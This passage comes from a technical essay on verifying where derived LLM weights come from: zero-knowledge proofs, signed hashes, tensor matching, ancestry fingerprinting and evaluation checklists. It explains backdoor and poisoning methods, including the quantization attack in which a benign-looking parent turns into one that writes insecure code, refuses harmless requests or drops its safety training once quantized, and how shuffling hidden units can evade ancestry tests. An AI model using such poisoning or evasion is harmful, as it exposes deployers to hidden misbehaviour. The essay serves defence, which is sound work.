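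Early proofs covered only small models. One of the first systems handled logistic regression, a simple statistical model (*A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*, 2025). *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method for neural networks that took tens of seconds with ten million parameters. Another system, Kaizen, keeps the proof short for long training runs. Each step's proof also shows that the previous step's proof was valid, so the verifier needs only the last one (*Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network*, 2023). Kaizen is slow, though. Srivastava and colleagues report 22 minutes for one batch of 16 inputs on VGG-11, an image model, and *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports about 15 minutes per training step.

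LoRA makes proofs feasible for larger models because most of the weights don't change. In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove the forward pass, the backward pass and the weight update for adapters on one matrix per layer. They tested six models with 3 to 13 billion parameters on an A100. For one training step on a single example, generating the proof took 122 to 249 seconds, and computing the commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds. Verification took less than four seconds.

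Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, claim much better results, with 17 to 31 seconds per step and a final proof of 4 to 6 MB that takes less than 0.2 seconds to verify. Their proof is also supposed to show that the model came from a public parent and a committed dataset, which is what a lineage record needs. I would not rely on these figures without independent confirmation, because the abstract gives no model size and the paper contains long passages about Wi-Fi sensing and keystroke eavesdropping that have little to do with fine-tuning.

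These proofs don't connect directly to model signatures. They use whole numbers instead of floats, so an ordinary GPU run would give slightly different weights from the ones in the proof. The trainer has to plan for the proof before training and release the weights that the proven calculation produced. The commitment to the parent also differs from the SHA-256 hash in the publisher's manifest. If the parent is public and the trainer discloses any random values used in the commitment, a verifier can convert the signed files to the same whole numbers and recompute the commitment.

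Liang and colleagues' method, which they call a proof of training, proves how well a finished model scores but not how it was made. The trainer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test texts, so the trainer can't tailor the model to them. The trainer then proves the model's score on those texts. For the operations that the prototype covers, a proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The proving time doesn't depend on how long the training took. In the Coalition for Secure AI's terms, the proof is strong evidence for a property claim, but it provides no evidence about the model's parent.

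A company that offers a model only through an online service could instead prove that it used a particular parent and adapter to produce an answer. Liao and colleagues report that such proofs exist for adapter-free models with up to 13 billion parameters, and that one system takes less than 25 seconds for GPT-2. The same techniques should work with an adapter, which adds only a few small matrix multiplications per layer. The proof would show which weights produced the answer, but not how the adapter was trained.

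### Hashing and signing weights on the GPU

Several of these methods require hashing large models frequently. Gan and Ghodsi report that GPT2-XL, with 1.6 billion parameters, takes 34 seconds to save to disk and up to 26 seconds to hash on a CPU. Their system, Sentry, hashes and signs the weights while still in GPU memory, so a trainer can sign each checkpoint during the run.

Sentry's fastest version was up to 269 times faster than the CPU when using the SHA-3 hash function. The speedup for SHA-256 on the main test GPU was only 1.1 to 30 times, because CPUs have special instructions for SHA-256. The fastest version needed 54 MB of extra memory for GPT2-XL, and signing a single digest took about 9 milliseconds. Four types of GPU produced the same digests.

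Sentry computes its SHA-256 digest from a Merkle tree over small blocks of the weights in memory, so the digest doesn't match the file hashes in an OMS manifest, and a publisher has to sign it separately.

For training data, Sentry hashes each record separately and adds the hashes, so the total doesn't depend on the order of the records. A trainer can shuffle records from several providers and still check each provider's signature at the end. With small batches, this took 13% of the data-loading time for a set of images and 5% for a set of texts, compared with 41% and 76% on a CPU. A program in a TEE could hash its training records the same way. To replay the training exactly, the trainer would have to record the order separately.

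Gan and Ghodsi assume that whoever runs Sentry is honest. A signed checkpoint shows which weights were in the GPU's memory when it was signed, but not how they got there.

Spoczynski and Melara have a similar system at Intel. They say it cuts the time to check a 100 GB model from minutes to seconds. They also claim it takes less than a millisecond per gigabyte, but this can only apply to data already on the GPU. Copying 100 GB to the GPU takes about three seconds at the connection speed they give, 32 GB per second. Their system reuses earlier results for parts of a model that haven't changed. This saves time after a small fine-tune, but reusing a result is safe only if nobody could have altered that part in the meantime.

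### Matching unchanged tensors to the parent

Many fine-tunes change only some of a model's tensors. The trainer may freeze most layers, or merge an adapter that affects only certain matrices. In a model built like Meta's Llama 3 8B, the matrices that Liao and colleagues adapt hold about 1.7% of the weights. After merging such an adapter, the other tensors should still be identical to the parent's.

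A verifier doesn't need the training data to check which tensors fine-tuning left unchanged. They download the parent, verify its signature, hash each tensor in both models and compare the hashes of tensors with the same name. If the parent's publisher had signed a hash for each tensor, as Sentry's per-layer option allows, the verifier wouldn't need to download the parent's weights.

Two tensors with millions of identical values can't arise independently, so a match shows that somebody copied those weights. They may have copied them from another fine-tune with the same frozen layers rather than directly from the signed parent. A match also doesn't rule out a backdoor in the tensors that changed, and a backdoor may need very few weights. Liu and Tsai's targeted edit, for example, changed a single row of one matrix.

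Some mismatches are harmless. Saving a bfloat16 model in float16 changes the bytes of every tensor. Adding words to the vocabulary gives the embedding tensor extra rows and a new hash, so the verifier should compare the old rows one by one. Some programs also rename tensors or join several into one.

The comparison can also work after quantization. If a verifier quantizes the parent with the same recipe and build used for the derivative, and neither used an importance matrix, the unchanged tensors should still be identical. With an importance matrix, they probably won't match, because a change in an early layer alters the values that pass through later ones.

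### A fine-tune on confidential records

Suppose a company fine-tunes example/model-8B, the signed parent from the earlier examples, on 20,000 confidential insurance claims. A hospital wants to run the fine-tuned model on its own computers, but its security team has approved only the parent. The company has to show which parent it used without revealing the claims.

The easiest solution is for the company to train a LoRA adapter and deliver it unmerged. The hospital downloads the parent model from its publisher, verifies the signature, and loads the signed adapter alongside the parent. The hospital knows which parent it is running because it fetched the files itself, but it still has to test the adapter's behaviour. If the hospital's software needs a merged model, the company can supply the adapter and the merge settings so that the hospital can repeat the merge.

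Full fine-tuning takes away this option, because there is no separate adapter and probably few unchanged tensors. The company then has to choose among the other kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Who else sees the claims | Whom or what the hospital trusts | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed lineage record | Nobody | The company | A few minutes |
| Replay | An auditor | The auditor | A second full run |
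| TEE | Nobody | The hardware makers and whoever reviewed the program | Reviewing the program; slower training |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Nobody | The proof method and its software | Too much at present |

The last entry follows from Liao and colleagues' measurements, even though proving an adapter takes less compute than proving a full fine-tune. Three passes over 20,000 claims make 60,000 training examples. At 278 to 803 seconds per example, the proofs would take about 4,600 to 13,400 GPU-hours. Training the adapter itself would take two or three hours if the claims average 500 tokens. Unless the proofs can be combined, the commitments alone would total 8 to 14 TB.

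I think the company should sign a lineage record in any case, and save the data order, the seeds and some checkpoints so that an auditor can replay the run if the hospital asks. The auditor should treat the checkpoints as confidential too, because a trained model can memorize some of its training records. If the company has to delete the claims after a certain period, the auditor has to replay the run before then.

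## Deciding whether to run a derived model

A user who finds a derived model on a hub can decide whether to run it by answering five questions in order:

1. Does the file have a valid signature?
2. Does the user accept this signer?
3. Does a lineage record connect the file to a parent the user accepts?
4. Has a rebuilder the user trusts reproduced the file?
5. Has anyone tested this exact file on the work it will do?

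The questions that take the least work come first. If rebuilders have already published their results, the user can answer the first four from the file's hash and a few signed statements, without opening the file. Opening it is itself a risk. OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes an error in llama.cpp's GGUF parser, rated 8.9 out of 10 for severity, that can make the program read and write memory outside the space reserved for the file. The maintainers have fixed this error, but a user should still run the first tests with an up-to-date program on an isolated machine that holds no private data.

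If a signature fails to verify, the user should stop until they find out why. A missing signature is less serious if a trusted rebuilder has reproduced the model exactly or the user has a signed report from protected hardware, but neither makes up for a missing test.

A test result applies only to the exact file tested, which is identified by its hash rather than its name. Patodiya (2026), in *Broken on Arrival*, tested 327 GGUF files in August 2026 and later retested a sample. Between the two tests, the registry had replaced one of the sampled files under the same name, so the earlier result no longer applied to what users were downloading.

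### Three files

**A developer's own GGUF.** Suppose the publisher of example/model-8B had made and signed model-Q4.gguf itself. A user who already accepts this publisher can answer yes to the first two questions. A lineage record adds less than usual because the same party vouches for both models, but it still identifies the parent's version. A bank may care that a rebuild would reveal a break-in on the publisher's conversion machine, but a hobbyist probably won't. If the publisher uploaded the file without signing it, the user depends on the security of the publisher's hub account.

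Files in Ollama's official library are published by the registry's operator, so "official" doesn't mean that they come from the models' developers. In that library, Patodiya found four low-bit versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B that solved none of 164 programming tasks. Qwen, the model's developer, publishes GGUF files at only two of those four quantization levels, and those files solved 102 and 125 of the tasks.

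**A well-documented third-party GGUF.** A user who accepts Liu and Tsai's rebuild of bartowski's 4-bit Qwen3.5-0.8B doesn't have to trust bartowski for the quantization step. Somebody still has to check the conversion from Qwen's checkpoint, the tokenizer and the chat template, and then test the file like any other. Good documentation doesn't guarantee good performance. The Q3_K_M version of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B from bartowski solved 81 of the 164 tasks, while the registry's 4-bit file solved 132.

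**An anonymous merge.** A new account uploads a single file, and the model card describes it as a blend of several unnamed medical models. There is no signature, record or merge configuration, so the answer to the first four questions is no, and without the parent models nobody can rebuild the merge to change those answers. Tests alone can't rule out a backdoor, so the file is suitable only for experiments on an isolated machine with public data. Anyone who needs a medical merge for real work should make one from signed parents. To find out where this file came from, a user can look for traces of its ancestors in the weights.

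### How weights reveal common ancestry

Training starts from random numbers, and a fine-tuned model keeps many traces of its parent's random start. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, use one such trace, the order of the hidden units, which are the thousands of small calculations inside each layer. Their order is arbitrary, because shuffling them together with their connections leaves the model's output unchanged. Two models with separate random starts would have similar units in the same positions only by chance, but a fine-tuned model normally inherits its parent's order.

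The test pairs each hidden unit in one model with a similar unit in the other and measures how well the positions agree:

$$r = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{h} d_i^2}{h(h^2-1)}$$

Here $h$ is the number of units and $d_i$ is the difference in position between unit $i$ and its partner. If every unit pairs with the one in its own position, all the differences are zero and $r$ is 1. For unrelated models, $r$ is close to 0. Even with ten units, an unrelated model would produce a perfect match in only one of $10!$ (about 3.6 million) cases.

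The program converts $r$ into a p-value, the probability that unrelated models would agree at least this much. A user who calls two models related whenever the p-value is below 0.001 will wrongly link about one unrelated pair in a thousand, even if both models were trained on the same data. Zhu and colleagues compared all 210 pairs among 21 models with the same architecture. For all 69 related pairs, the p-value was too small for the computer to represent. One of the related models, Llemma, had started from its parent's weights and then been trained on another 750 billion tokens.

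Someone hiding a model's origin can defeat this test by shuffling the hidden units. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second version that pairs the two models' units twice, using two matrices that any shuffle must rearrange in the same way, and checks whether the pairings agree. It has no guaranteed error rate, but in their experiments it identified every related pair of models, and its results for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread about as evenly as true p-values would be. It still worked after they retrained one layer of a model from scratch, and it could show which layers Meta had reused from Llama 3.1 8B in the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

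Both versions need the weights. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, need only a model's answers, so their test also works on online services. They send $T$ random prompts to a suspected parent $f$ and child $g$ and calculate how often the next token is the same:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_j) = g(x_j)\right]$$

The term in the sum is 1 if the two tokens match and 0 if they don't. Unrelated models also agree sometimes, so the test calls $g$ a child of $f$ only if $g$ agrees with $f$ significantly more often than with each of several control models. On benchmarks with over 600 models of up to four billion parameters, 90–95% of the links the test reported were real, and it found 80–90% of the real links. Nikolić and colleagues assume that nobody is trying to evade the test. False links would make up a larger share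 of the reported links in a search where few of the candidates are related.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) presents tests that have exact error rates and can work from a model's output, but they require at least part of the parent's training data in its original order. They also need either a lot of text from the suspected child or a set of newly trained models for comparison. A developer could use them to investigate a suspected copy, but they are too demanding for someone choosing a model to download.

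### Cisco's Model Provenance Kit

In 2026 Cisco released the Model Provenance Kit, an open-source program that estimates whether two models share an origin. It first compares their configurations. If these don't settle the question, it calculates five signals from the weights:

| Signal | What the program compares |
|---|---|
| Embedding anchor similarity | How the vectors that represent tokens lie in relation to each other |
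| Embedding norm distribution | The lengths of those vectors, which reflect how common the words were in training |
| Norm layer fingerprint | The small normalization layers, which fine-tuning hardly changes |
| Layer energy profile | How the size of the weights varies from the first layer to the last |
| Weight-value cosine | The weights themselves, in a sample of matching layers |

The program combines the signals into a score between 0 and 1. It also compares tokenizers but leaves them out of the score, because unrelated models often share a tokenizer. A user can compare two models, or scan one model against a database of about 150 base models.

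Cisco tested the kit on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* reports 98.1% precision, 94.6% recall and 96.4% accuracy at a threshold of 0.70. These percentages correspond to three missed relationships and one false link. Cisco attributes all four errors to extreme changes, such as shrinking a model from 12 layers to 4 or rebuilding its vocabulary. Such changes explain missed relationships well, but it is unclear why they would produce a false link.

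One false link in 56 is a rate of 1.8%, which would produce two or three false links in a scan against 150 unrelated models. The real number is probably lower, because Cisco deliberately included difficult pairs, but a single match in a scan still needs a closer look. Users should also check which stage produced the match, because according to Cisco, the first stage can classify two models as related when their architecture specifications are identical. Zhu and colleagues trained two models with the same architecture and data but different random starts, and the researchers' weight tests correctly treated the models as independent.

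The two groups also define ancestry differently. Cisco counts a distilled model, which learns from an older model's outputs, as a descendant of that model, but Zhu and colleagues count it as independent if it started from its own random weights. If the two tests give different answers, the cause may therefore be this difference in definition rather than an error.

### Why common ancestry is not enough

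The better an ancestry test recognizes heavily altered models, the less a match reveals about alterations. A test that can still link Llemma to its parent after 750 billion tokens of training will also link a copy to its parent after someone has fine-tuned it for a few hours to insert a backdoor. A small targeted edit like Liu and Tsai's would hardly affect any of the signals above.

A match doesn't identify the exact parent. Two fine-tunes of the same base model count as related even though neither comes from the other. The hidden-unit test also can't tell which of two related models is the parent. If a developer made version 2 by training version 1 further, a derivative of either will match both. Exactly identical tensors could narrow down the possible parents, but a quantized or fully fine-tuned model may have none.

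For the anonymous merge, a scan might show that the weights come from the Llama 2 family. This could matter for the licence, or rule out a claim that the uploader trained the model from scratch, but it isn't a reason to approve the file. According to the card for Cisco's fingerprint database on Hugging Face, a match is "not cryptographic proof of provenance". Cisco also says, in research with its partner VAIL, that this kind of analysis doesn't establish whether a deployment is secure.

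### What a faithful derivative can hide

A user can establish that the well-documented GGUF is exactly what quantizing the parent produces, which is much stronger evidence than a statistical match. But the file can misbehave even if the parent passes every test. Egashira, Staab and colleagues showed in *Mind the Gap* (ICML 2025) how an attacker can prepare a parent that behaves well until it is quantized.

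The attack works because many full-precision models round to the same quantized model. If neighbouring 4-bit values are 0.02 apart, every weight between 0.09 and 0.11 becomes 0.10. The attacker first trains a model to misbehave and estimates how far each weight can move without changing its rounded value. They then retrain the model to behave well while keeping the weights within those limits. The result looks harmless, but an honest user who quantizes it gets something close to the misbehaving model. In GGUF formats the limits are only estimates, because the search for scales makes each weight's rounded value depend on the other weights in its block, but they were accurate enough for the attack to work.

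Egashira and colleagues tested three models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and nine GGUF formats. The table gives the largest effects for Llama 3.1 8B when they prepared one parent for all nine formats:

| Behaviour | Original model | Prepared parent | Prepared parent after quantization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code without detected vulnerabilities | 71.5% | 100.0% | 11.3% |
| Answers that mention McDonald's | 0.1% | 0.9% | 85.9% |
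| Refusals of harmless requests | 0.7% | 1.6% | 31.7% |

A user who compared the original model and the prepared parent on code security would choose the prepared parent. Ordinary benchmarks don't reveal the quantized model's flaw either. In Q4_K_M format, the version that wrote insecure code scored 38.3 on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, while the original scored 37.9 at full precision. Yet nearly two thirds of the quantized model's answers on the security test contained a detectable vulnerability.

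In another experiment, Egashira and colleagues modified four small chat models so that quantizing them would undo their safety training. At full precision, attempts to make the models answer harmful requests succeeded at most 15% of the time. After 4-bit quantization, they succeeded 75% to 94% of the time. The code attack also worked with GPTQ and another method, HQQ, although Egashira and colleagues had not adapted it to them. The advertising attack had almost no effect with either method.

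Sharif's IETF draft gives an "88.7% success rate" for quantization poisoning without citing a source. The figure almost certainly comes from the paper by Egashira and colleagues, whose abstract reports 88.7% for insecure code. This is the drop in the share of completions free of detected vulnerabilities, from 100.0% for the prepared parent to 11.3% after quantization. Because the parent scored exactly 100%, 88.7% is also the share of the quantized model's completions that had a detected vulnerability. It is not the share of attacks that succeed, and it is the largest drop across all the formats. The same parent's drop in Q4_K_M was about 64 percentage points.

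The draft also says that the quantized models "pass all standard security checks", but the paper doesn't show this. The prepared parent model looked safe, but GitHub's CodeQL, a standard code scanner, found the vulnerabilities in code the quantized model wrote. The draft also says the adversary produces the quantized model, whereas in the paper the adversary publishes the parent and an innocent third party quantizes it.

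The draft's own remedy would not reveal this attack, because every entry in the quantizer's lineage record is true and every rebuild matches. The record would only show whose parent model was to blame. Users therefore have to consider who made the parent. A large developer is unlikely to attack its own users, but an attacker could plausibly deliver this attack through an anonymous fine-tune that a respected quantizer has converted.

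Adding a little random noise to the parent's weights before quantizing can disrupt the attack, because some weights then round differently. The right amount depends on the model. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.0001 was enough for Llama 3.1 8B, and 0.001 noticeably damaged it, but the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model needed 0.001. Anyone who uses this defence when quantizing a model also has to record the amount of noise, the seed and the program that generated it, or nobody can reproduce the file.

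### Files that are broken by accident

Quantizing an untampered model without malicious intent can also produce a useless one. Patodiya tested 327 files, made up of 305 downloads of code-capable models from Ollama's official library and 22 popular community files from Hugging Face. Each file was first tested on 15 easy programming tasks. If a file failed nearly all of them but a high-precision version of the same model did well, Patodiya tested the file on a full set of 164 tasks.

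Six of the 305 official files solved none of the 164 tasks, and one more solved at most six. All seven were 2-bit or 3-bit versions of models with at most four billion parameters. The library had 48 such files, so about one in seven of them was broken.

The broken files load normally and produce text at the usual speed. When Patodiya asked for a one-line function that returns the length of a string, a 3-bit version of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B generated a fluent introduction, the function's header and a description of what it does, but no function body.

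Patodiya rebuilt five of the seven files from the developers' checkpoints without an importance matrix, and every tensor matched, so a rebuilder would have confirmed all five as faithful derivatives. Most of them needed an importance matrix. With one, the 2-bit version of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B went from 0 to between 106 and 113 tasks, and two of the three 3-bit versions went from 0 to between 76 and 89. The third 3-bit version stayed weak whatever Patodiya tried.

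Each combination of model and format needs its own test, because neither the number of bits nor the method predicts which files will fail. With a matrix, the 2-bit version of this model did better than the 3-bit ones, and Patodiya doesn't know why. The same method without a matrix produced working versions of the 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family at every level.

Sometimes a model tests poorly because of its setup, even though its weights are fine. Two community versions of a DeepSeek coding model came without a chat template, so the program running them used a generic one, and they solved 16 and 18 of the 164 tasks. With the right template, they solved 98 and 101. Users should therefore test a model with the same program and template they plan to use in practice.

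This preprint is by one independent researcher and covers only code. An earlier version attributed the failures to faulty conversions because it compared the broken files with another quantizer's versions, which were made with an importance matrix. The rebuilds corrected this mistake. An outside user has also reproduced one of the failures on a different machine.

### Repeating the parent's evaluations

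A model card for a quantized file often lists the parent's benchmark scores, which were measured on a different set of weights. The four broken Qwen files would all have inherited a respectable score, and the quantized models in *Mind the Gap* would have inherited an outstanding one for code security.

A quick screen finds files that don't work at all. Patodiya's screen takes about 30 seconds per file on a consumer graphics card, excluding the download. In a random sample of 66 files that passed the screen and were tested on further tasks, none was broken. From this sample, Patodiya can say with 95% confidence only that at most 22 of the 223 files it represents are broken. The Kaitchup, a newsletter that evaluates GGUF files, starts with Math500, an easy set of mathematics problems, and treats a drop of more than 3% as a sign of a bad quantization.

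A file can pass a screen and still be much worse than its parent. The 2-bit version of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B solved 13 of the 15 screening tasks, but only 10 of 49 others, of which a 4-bit version solved 28. Patodiya also sets a low bar, counting a file as working if it solves more than 10% of the full set. This is reasonable for removing broken files from a registry, but a user with a particular job in mind needs to compare the derivative with the parent on that job.

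The best comparison gives both models the same questions and records which answers change. If both get 80 out of 100 right, the derivative may still have lost eight correct answers and gained eight others, and the lost ones may be the ones the user needs. If it instead loses 15 and gains 5, it is probably worse, because a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time if losses and gains were equally likely.

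For behaviour that should never occur, the number of tests limits what a clean result can show. If a model misbehaves on a fraction $p$ of ordinary requests, the probability that $n$ independent tests all come out clean is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 clean answers, a user can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of the model's answers to similar requests would be bad. The test can still miss a backdoor with a secret trigger, because those requests might not activate it.

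The tests should cover every reason the parent was approved. If a company chose the parent because it writes secure code and refuses dangerous requests, it has to repeat the tests for both on the 4-bit file. These tests would have caught the code attack and the jailbreak attack in *Mind the Gap*, neither of which uses a secret trigger. The tester can then sign a report that includes the file's hash, so others don't have to repeat the work.

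### Finding the descendants of a faulty parent

Suppose the publisher of example/model-8B discovers a backdoor after thousands of people have made derivatives. With lineage records, anyone can search for the affected files:

1. Take the hashes of the parent's weight files, such as 91d4….
2. Find every lineage record that lists one of them as an input.
3. Take the hashes of those records' outputs, such as 5d92… for the 4-bit file.
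4. Search for records that list these hashes as inputs, and continue until no new files turn up.

In the earlier examples, the search would find the 4-bit file and the DARE merge, and then any quantized version of the merge that had its own record. A company can compare their hashes with those of the files on its servers. Searching by the parent's name instead would also return derivatives of versions without the backdoor.

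The same records can be used to find files made by a faulty tool. In 2024 llama.cpp's maintainers found that their converter had been leaving out a setting for how to split text before tokenization. Two years later, 26 of the 305 official files that Patodiya examined still lacked it. Fourteen of them worked and 12 performed badly, although Patodiya couldn't establish that the missing setting was the cause. If every file had come with a record of the converter release that made it, the registry could have listed the affected files on the day of the fix.

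Copies under other names are easy to miss. One of the broken files, a 2-bit version of Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, is also in three Hugging Face repositories with unrelated names. Two of the copies match it byte for byte, so a search by file hash finds them. The third has the same tensors but different metadata, so only a search by tensor hashes would find it.

Ancestry tests can partly make up for missing records, and both Cisco and Nikolić and colleagues recommend them for this purpose. Suppose a company has 200 models without records, ten of which come from the faulty parent. At the error rates above, a test would find eight or nine of the ten, or perhaps all of them with Cisco's kit, and wrongly flag a few of the others. These results are acceptable for a first search, because the company only has to investigate the flagged models, but they are a poor basis for declaring the rest safe.

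Not every descendant inherits the fault. Further training may have removed a backdoor, and a quantizer may have replaced a faulty chat template. The company should stop using each descendant until it has tested that descendant for the fault or replaced it with one made from a corrected parent.

### Matching the evidence to the use

How much evidence a user needs depends on what the model will do:

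| Evidence | What it supports | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|
| A name and a model card | The uploader's word | Experiments on an isolated machine with public data |
| A match in an ancestry test | Some of the weights probably share an origin with a known model | Licence questions and searches for descendants, but not approval |
| A signature from an accepted signer | Who published the file, and that nobody has changed it since | Personal use, if the user trusts the signer and the file passes a quick screen |
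| A signature and a lineage record | The signer's claim about the parent and the transformation | Low-risk work in an organisation, after tests on that work |
| An exact match from trusted rebuilders | The file is a faithful derivative of the stated parent | Whatever the user would trust the parent with, after the same tests |
| An exact match, an accepted parent, and the parent's evaluations repeated on this file | The file is faithful and behaves acceptably in the tested situations | Production systems and confidential data |
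| The same evidence for a file the organisation made itself from a signed parent | The same, without trusting an outside quantizer | Uses where a hidden change could cause serious harm, with limits on what the model can do |
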